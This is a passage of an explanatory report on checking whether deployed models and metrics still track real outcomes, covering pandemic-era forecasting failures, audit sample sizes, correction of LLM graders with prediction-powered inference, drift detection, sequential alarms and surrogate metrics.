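The method behind the New York Fed's GDP nowcast works well when surprises in the data are small. In April 2020, American employers cut 20.2 million jobs, around a hundred times an ordinary month's change. Such extreme data made the model very hard to estimate, so the bank suspended the nowcast in September 2021. It relaunched the nowcast on 8 September 2023 (New York Fed, 2023). Between the start of the pandemic and the suspension, the bank's economists received first official GDP estimates for only six quarters, which gave them far fewer results to check the nowcast against than a French electricity forecaster, who receives 48 readings a day.

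The new model treats very large surprises as outliers, which reduces their influence on its estimates, and it allows the normal size of surprises to change over time. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what the model would have shown in 2020. In early May, after the job losses became public, its estimate of annualised growth for the second quarter fell to −143.1%. An economy can't shrink by more than 100%, so this estimate was clearly wrong even before the first official figure came out in July. By then, the estimate had recovered to about −36.5%, compared with the official −32.9%.

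The New York Fed presents this episode as a sign of the model's flexibility. The model did capture the direction and rough size of the collapse, but its final 68% range was much too narrow. The range was only 2.8 points wide, and the official figure was nearly four points from the central estimate. The reconstruction also included a special COVID factor, active only from March to September 2020, that was designed afterwards and that no forecaster had at the time. The economists acknowledge that their techniques are more recent than the events.

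The model's errors remained high after the worst of the pandemic shock. Its final estimates typically missed the first official figure by about 1.1 percentage points before the pandemic and by about 2.8 points from late 2020 to early 2023, even without the two most extreme quarters. For the first quarter of 2022, it estimated growth of 4.1%, but the first official figure was −1.4%. Any model might have been less accurate in such unusually volatile years, but a forecaster who expected accuracy to return to normal when the lockdowns ended would have been wrong.

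The bank made the same choice about training data as DoorDash. The old nowcast used only the most recent 15 years of data, while the new one uses everything since 1985. Recessions are rare, and Almuzara and colleagues argue that the older data provide more recessions and recoveries to learn from. They also argue that the new model can use the older data safely because it allows for changes in growth and volatility.

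### Sepsis alerts that nobody could judge

Some pandemic data can't show whether a model failed. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case.

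| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients flagged | 9% | 21% |

Much of the rise in the share of patients who triggered an alert came from the hospitals cancelling planned operations, which kept many of the healthier patients away. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to 14%. The remaining patients also generated 410 more alerts a day than the larger group had.

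Those extra alerts could mean that the model was correctly identifying sicker patients, or that it was mistaking COVID-19 for the bacterial infections that most hospitals' sepsis procedures are designed for. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Nurses had reason to complain either way, because even a correct alert takes up time, and more than a quarter of patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

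## How to check a metric against ground truth

A company can check whether a metric still tracks the goal by auditing a sample of recent cases. The result can be wrong if the sample is too small, if it leaves out certain kinds of cases, or if the reviewers make mistakes.

### An audit in six steps

The telecoms company from the earlier examples could audit its chatbot as follows:

1. State the goal precisely enough that two people would apply it in the same way. "The bot solved the problem" leaves open what to do when the bot gave good advice and the customer ignored it.
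2. Choose the ground truth. Here it is a reviewer's verdict, and the reviewer phones the customer if the records leave the answer unclear.
3. Draw chats at random from last month's live use, including chats that customers abandoned and chats that went to a human agent.
4. Have reviewers judge the chats without seeing the metric or any score from the model. A reviewer who knows that the company counted a chat as a success may look less hard for faults, which would make the metric seem more accurate than it is.
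5. Estimate the gap between the metric and the reviewers' verdicts, with a margin of error.
6. Repeat the audit on a schedule, and also after any change to the bot, the metric or the company's policies.

The company also needs a rule for chats that reviewers can't settle quickly. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes this problem at YouTube, where reviewers may need longer to confirm that a video breaks the rules than to clear it. Leaving out the unfinished cases would make violations look rarer than they are. Suppose the telecoms company's reviewers settle 360 of 400 chats and find that the bot solved 274 of those 360, or 76%. Depending on the other 40, the share for the whole sample could be from 68.5% to 78.5%. Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing.

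### Complaints, alerts and easy cases

Most companies already have some cases with known outcomes, such as complaints, and using them takes less work than drawing a new sample. But these cases usually differ from the rest.

Complaints come only from people who notice a problem and bother to report it. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, estimates the share of views that go to content violating each of its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, find that this share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because some people don't report harmful content they were looking for. For the telecoms company, a fall in complaints could mean that the bot has improved or that customers have given up complaining.

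A detector's alerts have the opposite fault, since they contain none of the attacks it missed. A sample with too many easy cases is a subtler problem. At launch, the bot solved 76% of all questions but only 55% of the hard ones, which made up 40% of the total. If reviewers skip half of the hard chats because they take too long, the audit will show a solve rate of 81%.

A larger sample of the same kind won't remove any of these biases. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) tested several statistical methods on housing data in which the chance of having a label depended on the unknown outcome itself. All the methods gave biased estimates, including the one that used only the true labels.

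### How many cases to audit

Suppose the company wants to detect a fall in the true success rate from p₁ to p₂ by comparing audits from two periods. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the number of cases it needs in each period is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%.

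| Fall in the true rate | Cases to audit in each period |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,800 |
| 90% to 89% | 14,700 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes a sample roughly four times as big. The total number of chats hardly matters, as long as the sample is a small fraction of it, so a company with a million chats a month needs to check about as many as one with 50,000.

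Detecting a large change in the gap takes far fewer reviews. In case B from the beginning of this report, the gap between closed chats and solved problems grew from 4 points to 25. If the bot solved but still transferred 2% of chats in each period, auditing about 55 chats per period would be enough to detect the change. A small audit is therefore worth doing even when the company can't do 680 reviews.

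Frequent audits also produce some false alarms. A company that makes a dozen independent comparisons a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 46% chance of at least one. Auditing a second sample before acting on a surprising result removes most false alarms.

### Rare failures

A random sample works badly when the failures that matter are rare. Liu reports that YouTube needs about 100 violating videos in a sample to estimate their prevalence to within 20%. If 0.4% of cases are failures, finding 100 of them takes about 25,000 random reviews. Even if reviewers find no failures in 300 random cases, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

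The solution is to review suspicious cases more often and then correct for having done so. Suppose the telecoms bot has 100,000 chats a month, and a risk model flags 2,000 of them as possibly containing dangerous advice, for example about a damaged power cable. The company reviews 200 of the flagged chats and 800 of the other 98,000. Each flagged chat in the sample stands for 10 chats, and each unflagged one stands for 122.5. If reviewers find 30 dangerous answers among the flagged chats and one among the rest, the estimate is

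30 × 10 + 1 × 122.5 = 422.5 dangerous chats, or about 0.42%

Without the weights, 31 bad chats in 1,000 reviews would suggest a rate of 3.1%, more than seven times too high.

The company has to decide how far to favour the flagged chats. Suppose that 15% of flagged chats and 0.1% of the others are really dangerous, which makes 398 in total. With 1,000 reviews, the standard error of the estimated total depends on how the company divides them:

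| Flagged chats reviewed | Other chats reviewed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (a purely random sample) | 980 | 199 |
| 200 | 800 | 121 |
| 500 | 500 | 142 |
| 900 | 100 | 311 |

Reviewing mostly flagged chats finds the most dangerous answers but gives the worst estimate, because each bad chat found among the few unflagged ones reviewed counts as 980 bad chats. Liu shows that for the best estimate, the share of each group sampled should be proportional to the square root of its failure rate. Here the flagged chats fail 150 times as often, so the company should sample them at about 12 times the rate, which gives the 200 and 800 in the table.

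Pinterest's system gives each item a sampling weight of

views × (risk scoreᵞ + a small constant)

The constant gives items with very low risk scores a chance of entering the sample. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but at γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. In live use, with γ = 1, samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

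A risk model can itself decay, which makes the estimate less precise but adds little bias. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk score less accurate, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, and their confidence intervals became 27% to 63% wider. The estimates stayed close because the weights depend on each item's chance of entering the sample, which the company knows exactly even when the score is wrong. But the company must keep sampling low-scoring items, because attackers may learn to produce content that scores low. Liu suggests drawing between a tenth and a half of the sample without regard to the score.

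### Correcting an automated grader

Even a well-designed audit of 400 chats has a margin of error of about four percentage points. A language model could grade every chat, but replacing human auditors with a classifier generally produces a large bias, according to *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-Commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*, a paper on monitoring errors in online shop catalogues.

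Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the grader's average over a large number of cases and subtract its average error on the audited ones:

corrected estimate = average of f over N unaudited cases − average of (f − Y) over n audited cases

Here f is the automated grade and Y is the human verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The subtracted term estimates the gap g between metric and truth. The 95% margin of error is

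1.96 × √[var(f − Y)/n + var(f)/N]

Suppose the grader passes 90% of a very large set of chats. Reviewers audit 400 others drawn from the same traffic. In 14% of these the grader passed a chat that the reviewers rejected, and in 2% it rejected a chat that they passed. The grader is too generous by 14 − 2 = 12 points, so the corrected estimate is 78%. The variance of the error is 0.16 − 0.12² = 0.1456, and N is so large that the second term hardly counts. The margin is therefore

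1.96 × √(0.1456/400) = 3.7 points

The 400 human verdicts alone would give a margin of error of 4.1 points, and adding the grader reduces it to 3.7. Without the grader, the reviewers would have to judge about 470 chats to reach 3.7, so the grader has saved them only about 70. If the grader and the reviewers disagreed in only 4% of cases, the margin with the grader would be about 2 points.

Survey statisticians have long used this idea, which they call the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to apply it to any machine-learning model, however inaccurate, without biasing the result. An inaccurate grader can still widen the margin. Suppose a second grader disagreed with reviewers on 26% of all chats, passing 20% that they rejected and rejecting 6% that they passed. The margin would be 4.8 points, compared with 4.2 from the human verdicts alone. Later versions of the method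 avoid this by multiplying the grades by a factor λ between 0 and 1 in both places where they appear in the formula. At λ = 0, the estimate ignores the grader. The best value is about 0.64 for the first grader, which reduces its margin to 3.6 points, and about 0.18 for the second.

### Why a good grader may stop saving labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how much this approach can save. If ρ is the correlation between automated grades and true verdicts, then each human label can do the work of at most

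1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. In the first example ρ is about 0.47, so 400 labels do the work of about 510. Dorner and colleagues also show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the grader agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case the grader can at best halve the number of human labels needed. In their tests on models from 2024 and earlier, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when strong models graded a much weaker one.

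This limit matters more as a product improves. A grader that was clearly better than the bot at launch may be no better after a few updates, and its uncorrected scores can then be misleading. Suppose several bots answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the grader does, plus some others. The grader marks a bot wrong whenever it answers one of those others correctly. Dorner and colleagues prove that the grader would rank these bots in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

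How often a grader agrees with people is a poor test of its usefulness. If a bot is right 90% of the time, a grader that passed a random 90% of its answers would agree with the truth in 82% of cases and have no average bias, but its grades would contain no information about which answers were right.

The audited chats also have to come from the same period as the chats the grader scores. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, warns that drift between the two could make the correction less accurate. Suppose the first grader passes 85% of chats six months later. Subtracting the old 12 points gives 73%. But if the grader still passes 97% of good chats and 64% of bad ones, the true rate must be 63%. The gap has grown because there are now more bad chats, and the grader passes most of them. The reviewers should also avoid chats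 the developers used to train the grader. As Song and colleagues show, reusing such data makes the grader's errors look smaller than they are and the confidence intervals too narrow.

### A test in an Indian shopping app

Amazon tried the method on a shopping app in India whose users often mix Hindi and English in their searches. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) tested whether a language model could improve the results by rewriting those searches first. The researchers had two versions to test and no team of annotators. Experts spent two hours judging the results of 100 searches, and Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, judged 8,400 more. The table shows the share of the top four results that were relevant, by a strict standard. Amazon disguised the absolute levels, so only the differences between versions are very informative.

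| | No rewriting | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts only | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Automated grades only | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Corrected estimate | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |

The automated grades slightly favoured version 2, while the corrected estimate favoured version 1. In a live test, version 1 raised daily sales by 4.07% and version 2 by 1.74%, so the corrected estimate was right about which version was better.

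The result is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. The 100 human verdicts had already ranked the versions correctly without the grader. The corrected estimates for the two versions were less than a point apart, and when partly relevant results also counted, version 2 was ahead by 0.1 points. The evidence that the method reduces error is also unclear. On a public dataset with 30 human-labelled searches, Divekar and Majumder report that it reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points. Elsewhere the paper gives 4.45 for what appears to be the same test, which would mean no improvement.

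### Outcomes that the model's decisions hide

When a lender refuses a loan, no reviewer can look up whether the applicant would have repaid. To find out how often such applicants repay, the lender has to approve some of the people the model would refuse, preferably chosen at random.

A PyData talk on fraud detection describes adding a small amount of randomness to live scoring. Suppose a bank's model would block 1,000 payments with scores just above its threshold. The bank lets 50 of them through at random, and 30 turn out to be fraudulent. It can then estimate that about 600 of the 1,000 are fraudulent and about 400 are genuine payments the model would have wrongly blocked. With only 50 cases, the margin of error is about 136 payments either way. If the average fraud costs $100, the experiment costs the bank $3,000. Keeping the experiment near the threshold limits the cost, but the results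 don't apply to payments with much higher scores.

A South African lender ran an experiment of this kind, though to study the effects of credit and not to test a model. *Expanding Credit Access*, by Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, describes how the lender encouraged its loan officers to approve a random selection of applicants it would normally have narrowly rejected. The sample contained 787 rejected applicants, and Innovations for Poverty Action notes that it left out anyone a loan officer considered egregiously uncreditworthy. According to J-PAL, the extra loans were profitable, but substantially less so than loans to more creditworthy customers. The old rule had therefore turned away some profitable business.

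The extra loans were small, short-term and high-interest, and they had mixed effects on the borrowers. J-PAL reports that perceived stress increased, although men had fewer symptoms of depression. An experiment that gives people something they asked for can still harm them, so a lender should limit the size of the loans and how it collects them. The loan officers kept some discretion, so the applicants they approved may have been more reliable than the whole group.

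Random assignment is also useful when users choose which model to use. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, point out that what influences this choice may also influence how people judge the answer. Suppose model A solves 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones, while model B solves 90% and 50%. If 80% of A's questions are hard but only 20% of B's are, A's success rate in the logs will be 75% and B's will be 82%, although A is better at both kinds of question. Sending a small share of questions to a randomly chosen model would reveal that A is better. Jin and Syrgkanis acknowledge that such experiments are scarce and costly, and propose combining a small one with the much larger logs.

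A company can also withhold the model from a random group. The jobseeker pilot that Liu and colleagues describe randomised which caseworkers had access to the recommendations. Comparing the two groups measures the tool's effect, which its accuracy alone does not. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations, so the comparison could reveal little about how good the advice was. Withholding a tool is easier to justify when nobody knows whether it helps, as in a pilot.

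Some effects take years to appear, and measuring them requires a control group that lasts as long. The advising trial at Georgia State University, for example, took six years. Its result also shows how a control group can disadvantage its members, since about seven more in every hundred control students might have graduated with the same help.

The harm from withholding treatment can be unacceptable in medicine. If the hospital in the earlier example withheld treatment from 100 high-risk patients a year to keep checking its predictions, about 15 more of them would have complications, and the estimate of untreated risk would still have a margin of error of nine percentage points. Once a hospital has good evidence that a treatment works, it should not keep an untreated group just to monitor a model. It could instead randomise only patients for whom the benefit is uncertain, with their consent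 and a rule for stopping early.

### When the ground truth is wrong

Human verdicts contain errors too, and these matter most when failures are rare. Let r be the share of real violations that reviewers recognise and f the share of acceptable items that they wrongly reject. If the true rate is θ, the audit will measure

rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose 1,000 of a million items violate a policy, r is 90%, and f is 0.1%. Reviewers who judged every item would find 900 of the violations and wrongly reject 999 acceptable items. The measured violation rate would be 90% too high, even though the reviewers were right about 99.9% of the acceptable items. Dobi and colleagues use this formula for language-model graders, but it applies equally to human reviewers.

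Reviewers' errors can also hide part of a decline. Suppose the telecoms company's reviewers give the wrong verdict on 5% of chats, whether or not the bot solved the problem. If its true success rate falls from 76% to 57%, the audit will show a fall from about 73% to 56%, or 17 points instead of 19. An error rate this small is tolerable if it stays constant, but reviewers get tired and change their standards, which can change the error rate.

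To detect changing standards, the company can have reviewers judge the same control chats again, mixed in unlabeled with the new ones. Suppose reviewers passed 76% of new chats in January and 70% in July, and judged the same 200 control chats both times. In July they failed 16 control chats that they had passed in January and passed 4 that they had failed, so the pass rate for the control chats also fell by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Most likely, the reviewers have become stricter and the bot is about as good as it was. If the verdicts on the control chats had stayed the same, the company would have had reason to think the bot had gotten worse.

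Control chats can also reveal reviewer fatigue. If the company shuffles the order of all the chats, those at the end of a shift should be no harder than those at the start. A difference in pass rates between the first and last hours then suggests that tiredness is affecting the verdicts. The company has to replace a control chat when its correct answer changes, such as after a new refund policy. It also needs to leave enough time between repeats for reviewers to forget the chat.

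Disagreement between reviewers shows how clear the standard is. The company can give some chats to two people who work independently and calculate Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each reviewer passes 90% of chats, they will agree on 82% by chance. An observed agreement of 86% then gives a kappa of 0.04/0.18 = 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers may well agree about the obvious successes but be close to guessing about the failures.

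Pinterest checks its language-model labels against the majority verdict of three human reviewers, which differs measurably from a single person's review. Dobi and colleagues attribute daily fluctuations for many of Pinterest's policies less to sampling error than to difficult labelling decisions and changes in what people post, so more labels won't help much. Pinterest sends the most influential cases to specialists, who decide whether the policy is ambiguous, the grader made a mistake or a new kind of violation has appeared.

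Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. If the telecoms company trained all its reviewers on the old refund rule, they would agree, pass the control chats consistently and approve the bot's outdated advice. Phoning a few of the customers who followed that advice would be more likely to expose the mistake than adding another reviewer with the same training.

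## Warning signs before the truth arrives, and what to do about them

A bank may need weeks to confirm a fraud, and a borrower may default only months after getting a loan. During this label delay, a model's owner has only the inputs, the predictions and whatever else is quick to measure. These can give early warning, but each warning relies on the assumption that something else has stayed the same.

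### Testing whether the inputs have changed

An input test compares recent cases with a reference sample from a period when the model worked. For a single number, such as a customer's age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value z, it compares the share of each sample at or below z, and it reports the largest difference:

D = largest |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If 30% of last year's customers were under 35 and 50% of this month's are, D is at least 0.2. With 200 customers in each sample, chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tries.

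An image has thousands of pixels, so testing each one is impractical. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of first reducing an image to a few numbers. Using the classifier's own output worked best. A model that sorts images into ten classes gives ten probabilities for each image, and the researchers tested each probability separately, dividing the usual 5% significance level by ten to allow for the ten tests.

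They then altered images of handwritten digits and small photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing some of one class. This is how often the method noticed:

| Recent images available | Small changes | Medium changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Many changes that such a test detects do no harm. The method found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this didn't affect the classifier's performance. To find out whether a change is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, then having people label the images that the second classifier is most confident are new. This takes far fewer labels than checking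 every image. But it examines only the strangest cases, so a company still needs an audit sample to measure its model's overall accuracy.

The inputs can also change because of a fault in the company's own data systems. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. Recorded listening might fall because people are losing interest, which makes them more likely to cancel. It might also fall because a database error has replaced some people's activity with zeros, which doesn't change their chance of cancelling.

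The researchers simulated both causes and tried to estimate the model's current F1 score without new labels. One method, importance weighting, gives more weight to old labelled users who resemble the current ones. Another, optimal transport, pairs current records with old ones and assumes that the outcomes carry over. The table shows each estimate's error, on a scale where a perfect F1 score is 1.

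| Simulated cause | Assuming F1 hasn't changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users are less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lose their activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was right, but when both causes were present, assuming nothing had changed worked better than either method. An engineer who sees an input alarm should therefore check the data pipeline before changing the model.

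### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. The procedure has three steps:

1. On past cases with known answers, adjust the model's confidence until its average matches the model's accuracy.
2. Apply the same adjustment to new cases and record the confidence in each predicted answer.
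3. Average the results.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence, 100 at 80% and 100 at 60%. If it is still calibrated, about 230 of the 300 predictions (90 + 80 + 60), or 77%, are correct.

The adjustment matters because neural networks are usually overconfident. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. If one of two answers leads by 2 points, its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. With T = 2, the lead shrinks to 1 point and the probability falls to 73%, but the predicted answer stays the same.

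*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that estimates accuracy from a confidence threshold instead of average confidence. If a model got 850 of 1,000 past cases right, the method sets the threshold so that 850 of those cases lie above it. If 780 of 1,000 new cases lie above the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The method works as long as the wrong answers above the threshold continue to balance the right answers below it.

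They tested both methods on image and text models. These are some of the average misses, in percentage points of accuracy, after temperature scaling:

| Test data | Average confidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of familiar kinds of object | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Objects of kinds missing from the training data | 29.9 | 18.3 |

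The models are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. But both methods did worst on unfamiliar kinds of object, where an owner would most want a reliable warning.

Accuracy is also easier to estimate than other metrics. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrate each class separately and combine several measures of confidence. Across three image-classification tasks, including one on skin lesions photographed at different hospitals, their estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points for accuracy, 14.8 for F1 and 24.1 for precision. With errors that large, an estimated precision of 80% would be of little use to a fraud team. The reported errors may also be slightly too low, since the researchers chose a different combination of methods for each task and metric.

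Li and colleagues say that users should check that neither the population nor the meaning of the labels has changed, and they recommend checking a small labelled sample when a shift is severe. Other methods rely on different assumptions. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that average confidence became less reliable as the mix of predictions changed, while a method that used the mix of classes in the training data mostly stayed within 10 points. That method could go wrong if the real mix of classes no longer matches the training data.

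### A change that no input monitor can notice

A monitor that receives only inputs and predictions can't detect a change in the correct labels if the inputs stay the same. If two months have the same P(x) but different P(y | x), an unchanged model still gives the same prediction for each input, so inputs and predictions together have the same distribution in both months. The monitor is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm in either month, even if the model is less accurate in one of them.

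The resulting error can be large. If a model answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy one month, and the right answer to every question flips the next, its accuracy falls to 10%. If the inputs and predictions haven't changed, an estimate based only on them will be the same in both months, so it must be off by at least 40 points in one of them.

The telecoms company's shorter refund window is a milder case, since the bot gives its outdated answers with the same confidence as before. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that we can work out the current accuracy from old labelled data and new inputs only if our assumptions about the change are strong enough to determine the new P(y | x).

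To notice such a change, the company needs information about outcomes, from audits or cheap substitutes for labels. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports, then compares them with an imaging model's predictions. This can reveal concept drift, but if the language model extracts the wrong diagnosis, the error will look like the imaging model's.

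### Alarms that stay reliable under constant checking

When labels arrive a few at a time, testing the model again after each batch produces extra false alarms. Someone who repeats an ordinary statistical test after every new label, with no end date, will eventually get an alarm even if nothing has changed.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with a sequential test. It uses U, an upper bound on the model's error rate before launch, and L(t), a lower bound on its average error rate over the first t cases since launch. The owner raises an alarm when

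L(t) > U + tolerance

The tolerance is the largest increase the owner is willing to ignore. L(t) must hold at every t simultaneously with high probability, and U must also be reliable. The chance of ever raising a false alarm then stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%, however often the owner checks.

A simple way to construct L(t) is to divide a permitted error probability δ among the checks, with a share of 6δ/(π²t²) for check number t. The shares add up to δ even if the checking never ends. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays by chance, then gives

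L(t) = observed error rate − √[ln(π²t²/(6δ)) / (2t)]

Suppose U is 12.5% and the tolerance is 5 points, so the alarm goes off when L(t) passes 17.5%. If δ is 2.5% and the observed error rate is 25%, the alarm takes about 1,700 cases to go off. A single check planned in advance would need only about 330. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds that need fewer cases than this simple one, but constant checking still needs more cases than a single planned check.

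The test tracks the average since launch, so a long good record can delay an alarm. If a model has a 10% error rate for 10,000 cases and then a 30% rate, its average takes another 6,000 cases to reach 17.5%. Starting a new test every day avoids this delay, but false alarms will then recur. A 5% false-alarm limit for each test guarantees only that they come at least 20 days apart on average, so the owner needs a much stricter limit. A 0.1% limit guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days.

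The test tracks errors, so harmless changes in the inputs don't set off its alarm. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred some images, drew zigzags over others and shifted others within the frame. Only the shifted images consistently set off the alarm, although they look the least damaged to a person.

The test still can't run until labels arrive. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) removes that wait by replacing the true errors with errors predicted by a second model. The paper's error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in error but still picked out 40% to 90% of the high-error cases. The false-alarm guarantee now also depends on the second model not wrongly flagging a larger share of cases after launch. Because that model uses only the inputs, it can't detect the new refund policy either.

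### Monitoring patients whom the model helped to treat

In medicine, even outcomes that arrive quickly can mislead, because doctors treat the patients a model flags. Monitoring only untreated patients leaves mostly people the model considered low-risk. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, warn that ignoring this can increase false alarms.

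Suppose a hospital has 500 patients with a 40% risk of complications without treatment and 500 with a 10% risk, and its model predicts both risks correctly. Doctors treat 80% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group.

| | Patients | Untreated | Complications among the untreated | Weight of each untreated patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 500 | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Low risk | 500 | 400 | 40 | 1.25 |

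Of the 500 untreated patients, 80 (16%) have complications. Comparing this rate with the average prediction for all 1,000 patients, 25%, would wrongly suggest that the model overstates the risk. Weighting each untreated patient by one divided by their chance of going untreated corrects the comparison. This gives 40 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 250 complications per 1,000 patients, or 25%, which matches the average prediction.

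*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) makes the same point about models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. If the hospital follows up with high-risk patients, estimates of accuracy and AUC will be biased unless they account for each patient's chance of receiving follow-up.

The weights work only if the records include the factors that determined who got treated and every group still has some untreated patients. If doctors trusted the model so much that they treated 99% of the 500 high-risk patients, only five untreated patients would remain, and each would have to represent 100 patients.

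Simulations by Feng and colleagues show that such over-trust may delay detection of a failing model. Their method builds on the CUSUM chart, which adds up small errors in the same direction until the total crosses a limit. They let the limit change over time and illustrate the method with a model that predicted nausea after surgery during the pandemic.

Some hospitals may also use an AI judge to block bad answers from another AI system before anyone sees them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinicians review samples of what the judge rejects as well as what it accepts. Otherwise nobody would find out when it blocked a good answer.

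### Fast proxies for slow outcomes

Companies that run A/B tests often can't wait for the outcome they care about. A video service may want to know whether a new design keeps subscribers for two months, but decide after two weeks using how often people watch. A fast measure used in this way is a surrogate. Let T be the version a user gets, S the surrogate and Y the slow outcome. The surrogate condition is

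P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Once we know how often someone watches (S), knowing which version they had must not help us predict whether they will stay (Y). The past relationship between S and Y must also still hold.

Suppose that in past data, 80% of frequent viewers stay for two months, compared with 40% of everyone else. A new design raises the share of frequent viewers from 50% to 60%, so the predicted share who stay rises from 60% to 64%. But if the design gets people to watch by playing videos automatically, and this annoys them enough to lower retention by 6 points in both groups, only 58% will stay, which is a loss of 2 points instead of the 4-point gain the surrogate predicted.

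A surrogate that worked in past tests can fail in this way whenever designers find a new way to raise it, and they will keep looking if their launches depend on the surrogate. It can also fail even if designers do nothing. For example, if a new rival attracts frequent viewers, so that only 60% of them stay, the same increase in viewing is worth 2 points instead of 4.

Netflix's past experiments suggest that surrogates can work well. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues of 200 Netflix A/B tests with 1,098 test arms, in which predictions from 14 days of data were 95% consistent with results after 63 days. However, the 63-day results would have justified only 79% of the launches based on those predictions. High consistency is also easier to achieve when most versions make little difference. If 90% of them had no clear effect, a surrogate that never detected anything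 would be 90% consistent.

A proxy can also be right on average but mislead for some groups of users. Amudala looked for this in 50 simulated tests made from a large advertising trial and 30 made from a short-video service's data. He counted a user segment as "fragile" if the proxy's effect in that segment pointed the opposite way from the overall long-term effect. The rate of fragile segments was 13% for advertising and 68% for video. Launch decisions based on the proxy still agreed with the long-term results 98.4% of the time on average.

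Both findings have limitations. The long-term results favoured launching in all 50 advertising tests and in 29 of the 30 video tests, so a rule of always launching would have done just as well. Amudala compared each segment's proxy with the outcome for all users, so the 68% isn't the share of segments in which the proxy was wrong. If a new design drove away heavy viewers, for example, a proxy that correctly showed this would count as fragile. Some disagreements may also be due to chance, since the study didn't correct for testing many segments. Checking a proxy by segment is still sensible, but the fair comparison is with the long-term outcome in the same segment.

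### Choosing a repair

After an alarm, a small audit can show whether the model, the metric or the data feed is at fault.

| What the company finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A data feed is broken | Repair the feed |
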